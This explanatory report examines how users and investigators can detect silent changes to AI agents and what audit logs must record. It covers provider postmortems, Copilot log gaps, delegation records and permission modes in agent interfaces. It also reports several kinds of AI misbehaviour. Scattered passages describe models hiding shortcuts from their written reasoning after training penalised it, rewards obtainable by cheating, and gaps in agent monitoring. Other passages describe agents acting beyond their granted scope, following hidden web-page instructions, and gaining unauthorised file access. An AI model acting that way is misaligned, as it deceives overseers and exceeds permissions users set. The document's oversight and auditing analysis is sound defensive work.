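Anthropic had investigated a similar wave of complaints the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, traced the problems to faults in the servers that run the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, that share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

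A faulty setting on another group of servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The remaining fault, in the compiler that prepares the model's code for the chips, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Anthropic exposed this bug by removing an earlier workaround that had been masking it.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company published the technical details, which it said it doesn't usually do, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Evaluations of the servers alone wouldn't have caught the faults of April 2026, which were in the harness.

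The change to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was much easier to spot. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of the version that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem was over within hours. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. It also promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI didn't explain how someone had been able to make the change.

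A published prompt lets outsiders review changes a company means to make. But the copy on GitHub is a declared setting, and the prompt in force is on xAI's servers. Someone who bypasses the review can edit the live prompt without updating the public copy. Publication would guard against this only if xAI's servers loaded their prompt from the public copy, or if someone regularly compared the two.

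### How many tasks it takes to see a small drop

Nobody needed statistics to notice what had happened to Grok. A small fall in an agent's success rate is different, because agents fail some tasks anyway. Suppose a change cuts the rate from 60 to 57 per cent. A tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to language models, gives the number of tasks as

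*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen false-alarm risk and chance of detection, *d* is the difference of 0.03, and *V* measures the random variation. If each version gets its own independent set of tasks, *V* = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.485, and *N* is about 4,200 tasks per version. A developer who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would need seven months to collect the second set, but medium effort was the default for five weeks.

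Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because tasks that both pass or both fail give no evidence about which version is better. If *f* is the share of tasks on which the results differ, then *V* = *f* − *d*². Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, put *f* at around 10 per cent when a company modifies a model to make it cheaper to run. At that rate, about 860 tasks are enough. Results would change on about 86 of them, with about 56 going from pass to fail and 30 from fail to pass. Across benchmarks with many questions, Kübler and colleagues could attribute drops as small as 0.3 per cent to a real decline.

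The saving from pairing depends on how repeatable the results are. Across 40 comparisons between different models, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of tasks by a factor of about two, not five. Agents on long tasks may also pass on one attempt and fail on the next when nothing has changed. If 30 per cent of results differ, the tester needs about 2,600 tasks. Pairing also requires access to the old version, which usually only the provider has.

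A serious fault that affects few sessions can barely change the average success rate. If a bug like the one in resumed sessions lowered success from 60 to 50 per cent in one session in 20, overall success would fall by half a percentage point, and an unpaired test would need about 151,000 tasks per version to detect it. A tester who knew to look at resumed sessions would need only about 385 of them per version. The broader set of evaluations that Anthropic has promised may therefore matter more than a larger number of tasks, as long as the new evaluations cover unusual conditions such as long pauses.

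### Pinned versions, notices and gradual rollouts

The simplest protection is a name that always refers to the same thing. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind each full model ID stays the same for as long as the ID exists. The guarantee doesn't cover aliases, which are shorter names that can move to a new model. Google Cloud has aliases that switch automatically to the latest stable Gemini model, and OpenAI lists a model name whose underlying version it will update regularly. Claude Code accepts both full names and aliases, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*.

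Pinning the model wouldn't have protected anyone in April 2026, because the fault was in the harness, not the models, as the software developer Simon Willison noted (Willison 2026). It wouldn't have helped in 2025 either, when the right model was running on faulty servers. To cover these cases, an identifier would have to change whenever the harness, prompt, effort level, treatment of old reasoning or server configuration changed, and somebody would have to store it with each action. Pinning the harness version has a drawback too, since a team that had stayed on a version just before 2.1.101 would have kept the context bug.

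OpenAI has tried returning a fingerprint with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. In an older post on OpenAI's forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reports getting two different fingerprints from four requests to the same model. If several configurations are normally in use at once, users can't tell from a new fingerprint whether the provider has changed something or the request went to a different server. A provider could fix this by publishing a list of current fingerprints with the date and purpose of each.

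Change notices work only for changes that the provider knows about, and only if people read them. Claude Code has recently had about one release a day, so few users can follow its changelog closely. Notices are more useful when users can refuse or reverse the change. When Anthropic recently moved saved selections of the model Fable 5.1 to the alias `fable`, the changelog gave a command for switching back, and business accounts moved only once their organisation allowed it. Changes to system prompts get less attention. One commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked Anthropic to at least tell users when the prompt changes, particularly because it had published benchmark results obtained with an older prompt. InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code delegates some work to the cheaper model Haiku, which the postmortem doesn't discuss.

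Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make the agent less capable. A gradual rollout gives the provider two groups of users to compare over the same days, and a company with millions of users can quickly collect 4,200 tasks per group. But two people with the same version of the product can then have different settings without knowing it, which is partly why the complaints in April were so hard to interpret. Recording each user's group and showing it to the user would remove most of this drawback.

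### Testing an API from outside

Customers can also check an API without the provider's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from commercial services with replies from the Llama models Meta released for anyone to run. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services produced measurably different output from Meta's originals.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Before a model picks each word or word fragment, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the highest of these. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services each hour for over four months and watched for shifts in the probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly released models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none at OpenAI. Monitoring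 one service this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through a large gateway returned the probabilities the method needs.

When an API returns only text, a tester can detect changes to the model by finding prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model tends to stop one of the words from appearing. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used such prompts to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched an entry in the changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected the name of one Mistral model to a different model. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first word the model produced.

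These tests can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether the agent got worse. They are also weak when only some requests are affected, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found for services that substitute another model part of the time. At the 0.8 per cent rate of August 2025, a test that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once in five days. Different software for running the same model can also cause false results. In April 2026 the API hadn't changed, so a correct test of it would have found nothing while Claude Code's users were having trouble. To catch that kind of fault, customers would have to run a fixed set of tasks through the whole product.

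### Why providers hold back

Some reasons for disclosing less are practical. Cherny said that hiding the model's reasoning saves the time needed to summarise it, and that most people don't read it. Users in the same discussion suspected that another motive was to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning. Probabilities can also be commercially sensitive, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal design. When the hourly monitoring researchers asked providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

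These are reasons to withhold the contents of a prompt or the details of a server, but they don't justify hiding that something has changed. A provider could publish a hash of its system prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does, without revealing the prompt itself. It could also report how many tokens the model spent on reasoning in each reply, as requested in the session-file audit. Users could then have measured a drop in reasoning directly instead of estimating it from the length of a signature.

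## What logs leave out and what they need to record

Customers who can't see a provider's settings often have to rely on its audit logs, which can be incomplete. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, finds and summarises a company's documents for its staff, and its audit log should name each file it reads. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found a fault in that log. Copilot sometimes read and summarised a file without the file's name appearing in the log entry, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*.

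Korman says in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he noticed the gaps by chance while generating log entries to test a product. Ordinary use could therefore have caused them too. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the fault "important" but gave it no CVE, and on 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros later tested the repaired service and found the file names in the log. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had presented the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so some logs may have been incomplete for a year.

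An investigator who finds no entry for a file can't tell whether nobody read it or the log missed it. Let *a* be the probability, before anyone checks the log, that someone read the file through Copilot. Let *r* be the probability that the log names a file Copilot has read. If the log contains no false entries, the probability that someone read the file even though no entry names it is

*a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)].

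Suppose *a* is 10 per cent. If the log records 99 per cent of readings (*r* = 0.99), an empty log lowers the suspicion to 0.1 per cent. If it records 70 per cent, the suspicion falls only to 3.2 per cent. If someone deliberately exploited the fault, *r* would be close to zero and the suspicion would stay near 10 per cent. Customers who hadn't heard about the fault would have assumed that *r* was 1.

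Numbering the entries wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the entry existed and only its contents were missing. A second record from another source might have, but there was none to compare, because when Copilot opens a file, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction and not an ordinary file access by the user. Korman thinks this design is correct, since the user didn't open the file directly. A customer can still test the log by regularly having Copilot read a known file and checking that the file's name appears, though this covers only the types of request that the test imitates.

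### Settings changes that left no entry

Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, used the same approach on Copilot Studio. In August 2025 they changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and compared the audit log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that the log had no entry for four kinds of change: changing how users sign in, changing the agent's conversation logging, sharing the agent and publishing a new version.

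Microsoft fixed all four by 5 October. By mid-November, the logs were again failing to reliably record changes to the sign-in and conversation logging settings. The logging setting matters most because switching it off also removes later evidence. In March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. A single successful test after the October fix would have missed the November failure, so customers need to repeat these tests.

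Microsoft has also added a log of what administrators do to agents. Microsoft (2025) announced that from late October the log would record when an administrator deploys, updates, blocks or removes an agent, or changes its settings, along with the administrator's ID. Customers don't have to switch the log on. According to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), Microsoft keeps the entries for up to 180 days, or 365 with a more expensive licence.

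An investigator can work out the current setting from a change log only if they know the starting value and have every later change. If an administrator loosens a setting in January and an investigator looks in September, a log that keeps entries for 180 days no longer includes the change, even though the loose setting is still in force. Regular snapshots of the full configuration solve this. Each entry in the change log should include the old value, the new value and the person responsible, so that investigators can check it against the snapshots before and after it.

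### Which request an action served

An administrator's ID identifies someone only if one person uses the account. According to an industry figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys. If five agents use one key and one of them deletes a table, the database log records the key but not which agent used it. Giving each agent its own key fixes that, but if an agent works for forty people, the log still doesn't show which of them made the request.

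An agent can also disclose information without making a tool call. Suppose an agent reads a salary file for a manager and keeps a summary in its memory. The next day, a junior colleague asks about salaries, and the agent answers from the summary. The file store's log correctly shows one read, on the manager's behalf, but not the disclosure to the colleague. To record that disclosure, the harness would have to log each time the agent uses stored material, along with the material's original source and the person for whom the agent first read it.

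Attribution gets harder when an agent passes work to sub-agents or handles several requests at once. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, which can cover many separate runs. In one of their examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, all within a short period. Grouping the five events by time suggests one task, grouping them by service suggests two, and grouping them by trace suggests five. (A trace links each step to the step that caused it.)

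Mishra and Sharad prove that no analysis can settle such cases in general if the records contain nothing about delegation. Let *g* be an assignment of the events to delegations and *X*(*g*) the records an investigator sees. Because no field depends on *g*,

*X*(*g*₁) = *X*(*g*₂) for any two assignments *g*₁ and *g*₂.

With *n* events and two delegations, each covering at least one event, there are 2*ⁿ* − 2 possible assignments, or 30 for the five events in the example. A shorter example in the paper fails because its two supposedly different assignments are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on that example. The proof follows almost immediately from the assumption, so how badly ordinary methods do in practice matters more.

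The proposed remedy is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. When someone delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier tied to that person's authenticated login and attaches it to every tool call made for the task. If the agent creates a sub-agent with its own delegation, the new identifier links to the parent, so one search can find the work of both. The gateway also translates each service's operations into a few common verbs, such as "read", "write" and "share". If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records the delegation as "unknown" rather than leaving the field blank.

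Mishra and Sharad tested several ways of grouping events on simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping by trace recovered only 6 per cent of the median delegation's events when agents read from several services in parallel, and 4 per cent when they often retried failed steps. In the sub-agent case it recovered all of them, but only because the simulation happened to produce one connected trace for each delegation.

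Methods that group events close together in time recovered all of the median delegation's events in all three workflows. However, the measure doesn't penalise a method for including events from other tasks, so a method that put every event into one group would get a perfect score. The paper's text and results table also attribute some of the figures to different methods.

The gateway's identifiers recovered every event that passed through it, but this result was guaranteed because the correct answers also came from the gateway. In the simulation, about 80 per cent of tool calls went through the gateway. If calls bypass it independently of one another, the chance that it records every call in a 20-call task is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. An organisation would have to route nearly all its agents' calls through the gateway before it could treat a delegation's record as complete.

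A delegation identifier also can't show what the user wanted. If a malicious document leads an agent to share a file, the record correctly attributes the sharing to the user's delegation, even though the user never asked to share the file. The gateway must assign the identifiers, because a compromised agent could otherwise attribute its actions to another task.

### Activity outside the records

Some activity is never logged. Microsoft says it does not log activity in some of the channels through which people use Copilot Studio agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents had gaps in coverage. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

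A list of what should be producing records makes such gaps easier to find, but only for tools on the list. If an inventory of an agent's access includes a payments tool and the gateway has never recorded a payment, either the agent hasn't used the tool or its calls bypass the gateway. Mishra and Sharad treat this kind of absence as a reason to investigate.

Operating-system logs can fill some of these gaps. A tracer attached to the kernel, the core of the operating system, labels each entry with the ID of the process and usually the ID of the parent process that started it. If the harness records the ID of the first process it launches for a tool call, an investigator can trace that process's descendants and attribute their activity to the call.

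The chain breaks when a command gives work to a program that was already running. If an agent schedules a job for midnight, the job's parent is the scheduler, not the agent's command, so the investigator needs the scheduler's log to connect the two. Tracing also produces many entries, since compiling one program can open thousands of files. Anthropic lists more monitoring of this kind among the security improvements it has made since April 2026. The monitoring is meant to show unexpected behaviour on its machines as it happens.

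### Written reasoning that training can damage

Unlike these records, the model's written reasoning comes from the system under investigation. Training can change what the model writes without changing what it does. For example, if the reward depends on its reasoning, a model can learn to leave out whatever lowers its score.

Anthropic and Google have both accidentally trained on models' written reasoning. Anthropic, which tries hard to avoid this, disclosed in August 2026 that it had happened in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. In April it had frozen changes to those environments for about a month and rebuilt the system, adding technical barriers against a recurrence and requiring rewards to follow an agreed specification. A wider check during the freeze flagged more than 10 per cent of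 the environments for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so the barriers still depend partly on people's judgement.

Google measured the effect of a similar mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted shortcuts only by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

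A customer reading a transcript can't tell whether the model's written reasoning was ever scored in training, so this training setting is hidden too. Developers could report with each model what share of its training runs scored written reasoning. They could also publish a measurement like Google's of how often the reasoning fails to mention a shortcut the model took, using tasks where the actions alone reveal the shortcut. If that share rises from one model to the next, a monitor should give less weight to reasoning that shows no sign of a problem.

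### One tool call, field by field

An investigator who has the model's honest reasoning and a complete list of its actions may still not know which settings applied. The harness can solve this by storing a snapshot of the system prompt, tool list and permission rules in force and linking each tool call to it. The snapshot may be too long to repeat in every record, so the harness can save it once and put only its hash in each record. A SHA-256 hash, a common choice, is 64 characters long whatever the length of the snapshot.

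The table shows what a linked record could look like. Most of the first eight rows come from an example by Mishra and Sharad, in which a user asks an agent to summarise the fourth quarter's sales and write a memo. The last six rows, which describe the settings, are invented.

| Field | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Time and event ID | 13 February 2026, 10:00:07; e3 | When the call happened |
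| Delegation ID | del_7b3a9c1e | Which request it served |
| Principal | user_12345 | Who delegated the task |
| Agent and instance | analysis-agent; agentinst_a9 | Which agent acted, and which running copy |
| Tool and operation | gdocs; documents.create | What the agent called |
| Action and outcome | write; success | What the call did |
| Resource | doc_q4_memo | Which document it affected |
| Trace and span | T3; S2 | Where the call came in the chain of steps |
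| Settings hash | 9f2c… | Which snapshot was in force |
| Deciding rule | Organisation's allow rule 14 | Why the harness let the call run |
| Human approval | Not required | Whether a person agreed to it |
| Token ID and scope | tok_31; create, edit and delete all documents | What the credential authorised |
| Source of the scope | Token issuer, checked at 10:00:00 | Whether the scope was verified or assumed |
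| Latest network probe | Outside host blocked at 09:59:00 | Whether one network restriction worked just before the call |

The eight original rows are enough to reconstruct what happened. The additions mainly help explain why the harness allowed it and what else the agent could have done.

| Investigator's question | Without the settings fields | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated the task, and which agent wrote the memo? | Answerable | Answerable |
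| Which other documents did the task affect? | Answerable for calls through the gateway | The same |
| Which model and system prompt did the agent use? | Unknown | In the snapshot |
| Why did the harness allow the write? | Unknown | The deciding rule and approval |
| Did this token authorise deleting the memo? | Unknown | Yes |
| Could the agent reach the internet? | Unknown unless it tried | Not the tested host, one minute earlier |
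| Did the settings change after the previous call? | Unknown | Compare the two hashes |
| Did the user want a memo this detailed? | Unknown | Still unknown |

The harness must take the snapshot from the values it has loaded. If it hashes a settings file instead, and a higher-ranked file overrides that one, the record will contain a valid hash of settings that never applied. The harness must get a token's scope from the issuer, since the people who hold a token can be wrong about its scope, as at PocketOS. It also needs to probe network access at the start of each run, which would have narrowed Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts.

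A snapshot's hash also changes if the same rules are listed in a different order or if a detail such as the time differs, so the harness should sort the entries and leave such details out. It should also keep tokens and passwords out of the snapshot and record only their IDs. A hash is useless to an investigator if someone has deleted the snapshot it refers to, so the snapshot must last at least as long as the records that cite it.

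Tools from different companies can exchange these records only if they use the same field names with the same meanings. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces and other monitoring data, has conventions for generative AI. The versions published in 2025 defined fields for the model requested, the model that replied, the number of tokens used, the tool called and the agent's ID. Recording the system prompt was optional, partly because it can contain sensitive material. The conventions didn't define fields for the approval mode or an access token's scope, but teams could add their own.

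Mishra and Sharad make a similar point about delegation. OpenTelemetry can carry an identifier from one service to the next, but it doesn't specify who may create the identifier, how it should pass to sub-agents or what a missing one means. But their own list of fields has no standard field for the permission rules, approval mode or scope in force.

An October 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that records should include the permissions, tool list and token scope in force when an action occurred, and the policy version that allowed it. It suggests that teams pick one consequential action a production agent took in the previous week and try to explain it using only existing records. This test takes little effort and would quickly show a team which of these fields its records lack.

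### Protecting the record from changes

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log since the event. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the previous code as well as on the entry itself:

*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

where *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, *c*ₙ its code and H the hash function. If someone changes entry 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later code computed from it. Deleting an entry from the middle has the same effect.

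Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every code after the change, or cut off the end. To guard against this, the system can send the latest code every few minutes to a separate organisation or to storage that the log's administrators can't alter. Anyone who later rewrites the log would produce codes that don't match the saved copies. Changes made between two saves could still go unnoticed.

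A hash chain protects only the entries the system wrote. It wouldn't have helped with the Copilot fault, because Microsoft's log would have preserved an entry with no file name. It also can't show that the harness reported its settings accurately.

Hardware attestation addresses part of that problem. A security chip records hashes of the software as the machine starts and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. Someone elsewhere can then check that the machine started the expected version of the harness. If the harness adds a hash of its settings to the signed statement, that person can also check which configuration the harness loaded. The chip can't check what happens after that, so the harness needs a new signed statement whenever a setting changes. The chip also can't check a token's scope, which another company's server determines.

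Otsuka and colleagues describe a related limit in systems that verify a running program before giving it a short-lived certificate. The certificate proves that a trusted program is making the request, but not what the program will do next. An agent can pass the check and then follow an instruction hidden in a web page. Attestation can therefore prove which configuration a machine started with, but records of individual calls are still necessary.

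### The cost of fuller records

The extra storage is modest if the records contain identifiers rather than full text. In a small test by Mishra and Sharad, adding delegation and related fields increased each record from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway took less than 0.3 milliseconds longer in 95 per cent of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead in large deployments.

Suppose a company's agents make 10 million tool calls a day. The additional 247 bytes per call come to about 2.5 gigabytes a day, or 450 gigabytes over six months. Copying a 50-kilobyte settings snapshot into every record would add 500 gigabytes a day. Recording a 64-character hash of the snapshot instead would add 0.64 gigabytes a day, plus one copy of each distinct snapshot. On these figures, storage is a poor reason to leave the settings unrecorded, as long as the full snapshot isn't repeated in every record.

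Privacy is a more serious objection. A log that connects every action to a person also shows an employer what each employee asked about and when. Mishra and Sharad's gateway does not log prompts or file contents, which reduces the exposure, but a file's name can be revealing by itself. Settings snapshots carry a different risk, because a list of tokens with broad authority would be valuable to an attacker. Companies can store the snapshots separately and give fewer people access to them than to the ordinary logs.

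Detailed logs can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log lists the files Copilot consulted, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search.

Deleting logs quickly reduces these risks but can destroy evidence before anyone knows they need it. Infosecurity Magazine described a case in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. A service that kept its logs for 30 days would have deleted its records of the access by then. A reasonable compromise is to delete prompts and file contents early and keep identifiers, settings hashes and snapshots for longer.

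### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems. These include systems used in recruitment, credit decisions and education, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A general coding agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk unless a company built it into such a system.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
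| 12 | Providers, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow the provider and deployer to monitor the system. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide likewise finds no specific guidance in the Act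 on what data to record.

None of the three articles mentions the settings in force. A regulator could argue that the articles cover them indirectly, because it is hard to identify a substantial modification without knowing the configuration before and after it. That reading seems sensible for a change of model or a major new tool, but it is less convincing for a changed approval mode or a token with a slightly wider scope, although either could matter a great deal in an investigation.

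The six-month minimum for keeping logs, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and *Article 26*, applies unless other Union or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for companies' retention schedules. A company that wants to keep personal data longer still needs a reason connected to the system's purpose.

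These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but left the three logging articles unchanged. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

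A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. For some regulated products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where the safety law covering the product offers equal protection.

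The same regulation gives the Commission's AI Office five years to act against infringements by the companies it supervises directly. Logs kept for only six months could disappear long before that period ends. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but this doesn't help if the company has already deleted the logs.

### Standards in preparation

Technical standards may settle what the Act leaves open. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and that a European counterpart intended to support Article 12, *prEN 18229-1*, had reached the consultation stage. CEN-CENELEC's listing gives 30 May 2027 as the European standard's forecast publication date, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. If the final text requires a record of the settings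 in force, developers will have little time to add them to their logs.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 and has also asked for information on agent security. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), one of the replies, compares 16 existing security frameworks with a list of 193 threats and finds the worst coverage for unpredictable behaviour and data leaks. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper that identifies five areas of work on agent identity. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the concept paper in April, it had no implementation guidance and therefore no list of fields for developers to record.

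## How interfaces show people what an agent is allowed to do

After something goes wrong, good logs let an investigator work out what an agent was permitted to do. The user needs to know sooner, when deciding what to ask for and whether to leave the agent running unattended. The user depends mostly on the interface for this information, and it often shows the agent's current permissions poorly or not at all.

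### The right action in the wrong mode

Psychologists found this problem in much simpler machines. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, listed the mistakes people made with an office copier. One was the mode error, in which someone believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another, and so chooses an action that suits the wrong mode. Norman also recorded default errors. People checked the copier's settings mainly when they wanted an unusual copy, and otherwise assumed, often wrongly, that the defaults applied.

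Sarter and Woods extended the idea to airliners in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* An airliner's automation can change mode by itself, for example when the plane reaches a target altitude. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulator through an aborted take-off. Sixty-five per cent didn't realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling the thrust, so they never disengaged it. Only four pilots managed the automation without error.

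Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 after its crew missed a change in the autothrottle's mode. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the American investigators' summary, the pilot pulled the thrust levers to idle during the approach, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three people monitoring the approach noticed, although HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine, points out that the word HOLD was displayed in green in front of each pilot. The aircraft slowed, sank and hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

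Coding agents typically have a read-only mode, a mode that asks before acting, and a mode that runs unattended. These invented cases show how a user can confuse the modes.

| The user believes | In force | What the user does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Unattended | Types "clean up the old branches", expecting to check each deletion | The agent deletes branches the user wanted |
| Read-only | Unattended | Asks the agent to investigate a fault in production | The agent tries a repair on the live system |
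| Read-only | Ask first | Approves a prompt quickly, thinking nothing can change | The command overwrites a file |
| Unattended | Ask first | Leaves a long job overnight | The agent stops at the first prompt |

Only the last mistake is sure to be harmless, and it is also the only one the user is sure to notice.

Claude Code's mode can change without the user choosing a new one. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans began opening in auto mode unless someone had set another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic announced the switch inside the product, but such notices have limits. In another case, Anthropic found that most users stayed on a lower effort level despite them. Claude Code also returns to manual approvals by itself after the classifier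 blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Keeping track of modes is easier for a developer than for a pilot on final approach, because the developer can stop the agent and check. But airlines train pilots to monitor modes, and few developers get comparable training.

### What developers can see

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the themes that came up. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 27.1 per cent considered agents transparent, 62.6 per cent partly or conditionally so, and 8.4 per cent not transparent. The interviewees were more critical. Four called agents transparent, three called them partly transparent, and six said they were not transparent.

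People based their confidence on what they could observe, such as changed files and the agent's displayed reasoning. Nearly three-quarters of the survey respondents said they fully understood how agents behave, yet 62.6 per cent doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee found individual permission messages clear but no longer knew what the agent was doing once permissions were bypassed. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

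When asked what they wanted, 56.1 per cent of respondents chose finer controls over permissions or resources, and 57.9 per cent chose persistent information or audit logs. Only one interviewee asked for the feature most relevant to hidden states, a lasting place to see which permissions are active. Those who chose persistent information or audit logs may mostly have had records of past actions in mind.

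The survey offered ready-made options, and ticking one takes no effort. Salerno and colleagues also recruited through their contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. The figures are decent evidence that developers feel they lack information, but not that they would use it. In the same survey, 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much text.

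### Why approval prompts are not enough

Even when an agent asks before each action, its user may not know what else it can do, because each prompt describes only one action. If an agent asks to run a test, the prompt doesn't mention the production token in a nearby file or the commands the user has already permanently approved.

The harness doesn't prompt users to approve actions that a standing rule already allows, so they see fewer prompts as the agent's access grows. An hour without prompts could mean that the agent did nothing risky or that its actions no longer needed consent. Standing permissions are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules covered either every command or everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive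 sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

Rejecting an agent's requests can be just as uninformative. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. It may have found a harmless alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the boundary they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

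People also approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in an earlier Anthropic account that Salerno and colleagues cite. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

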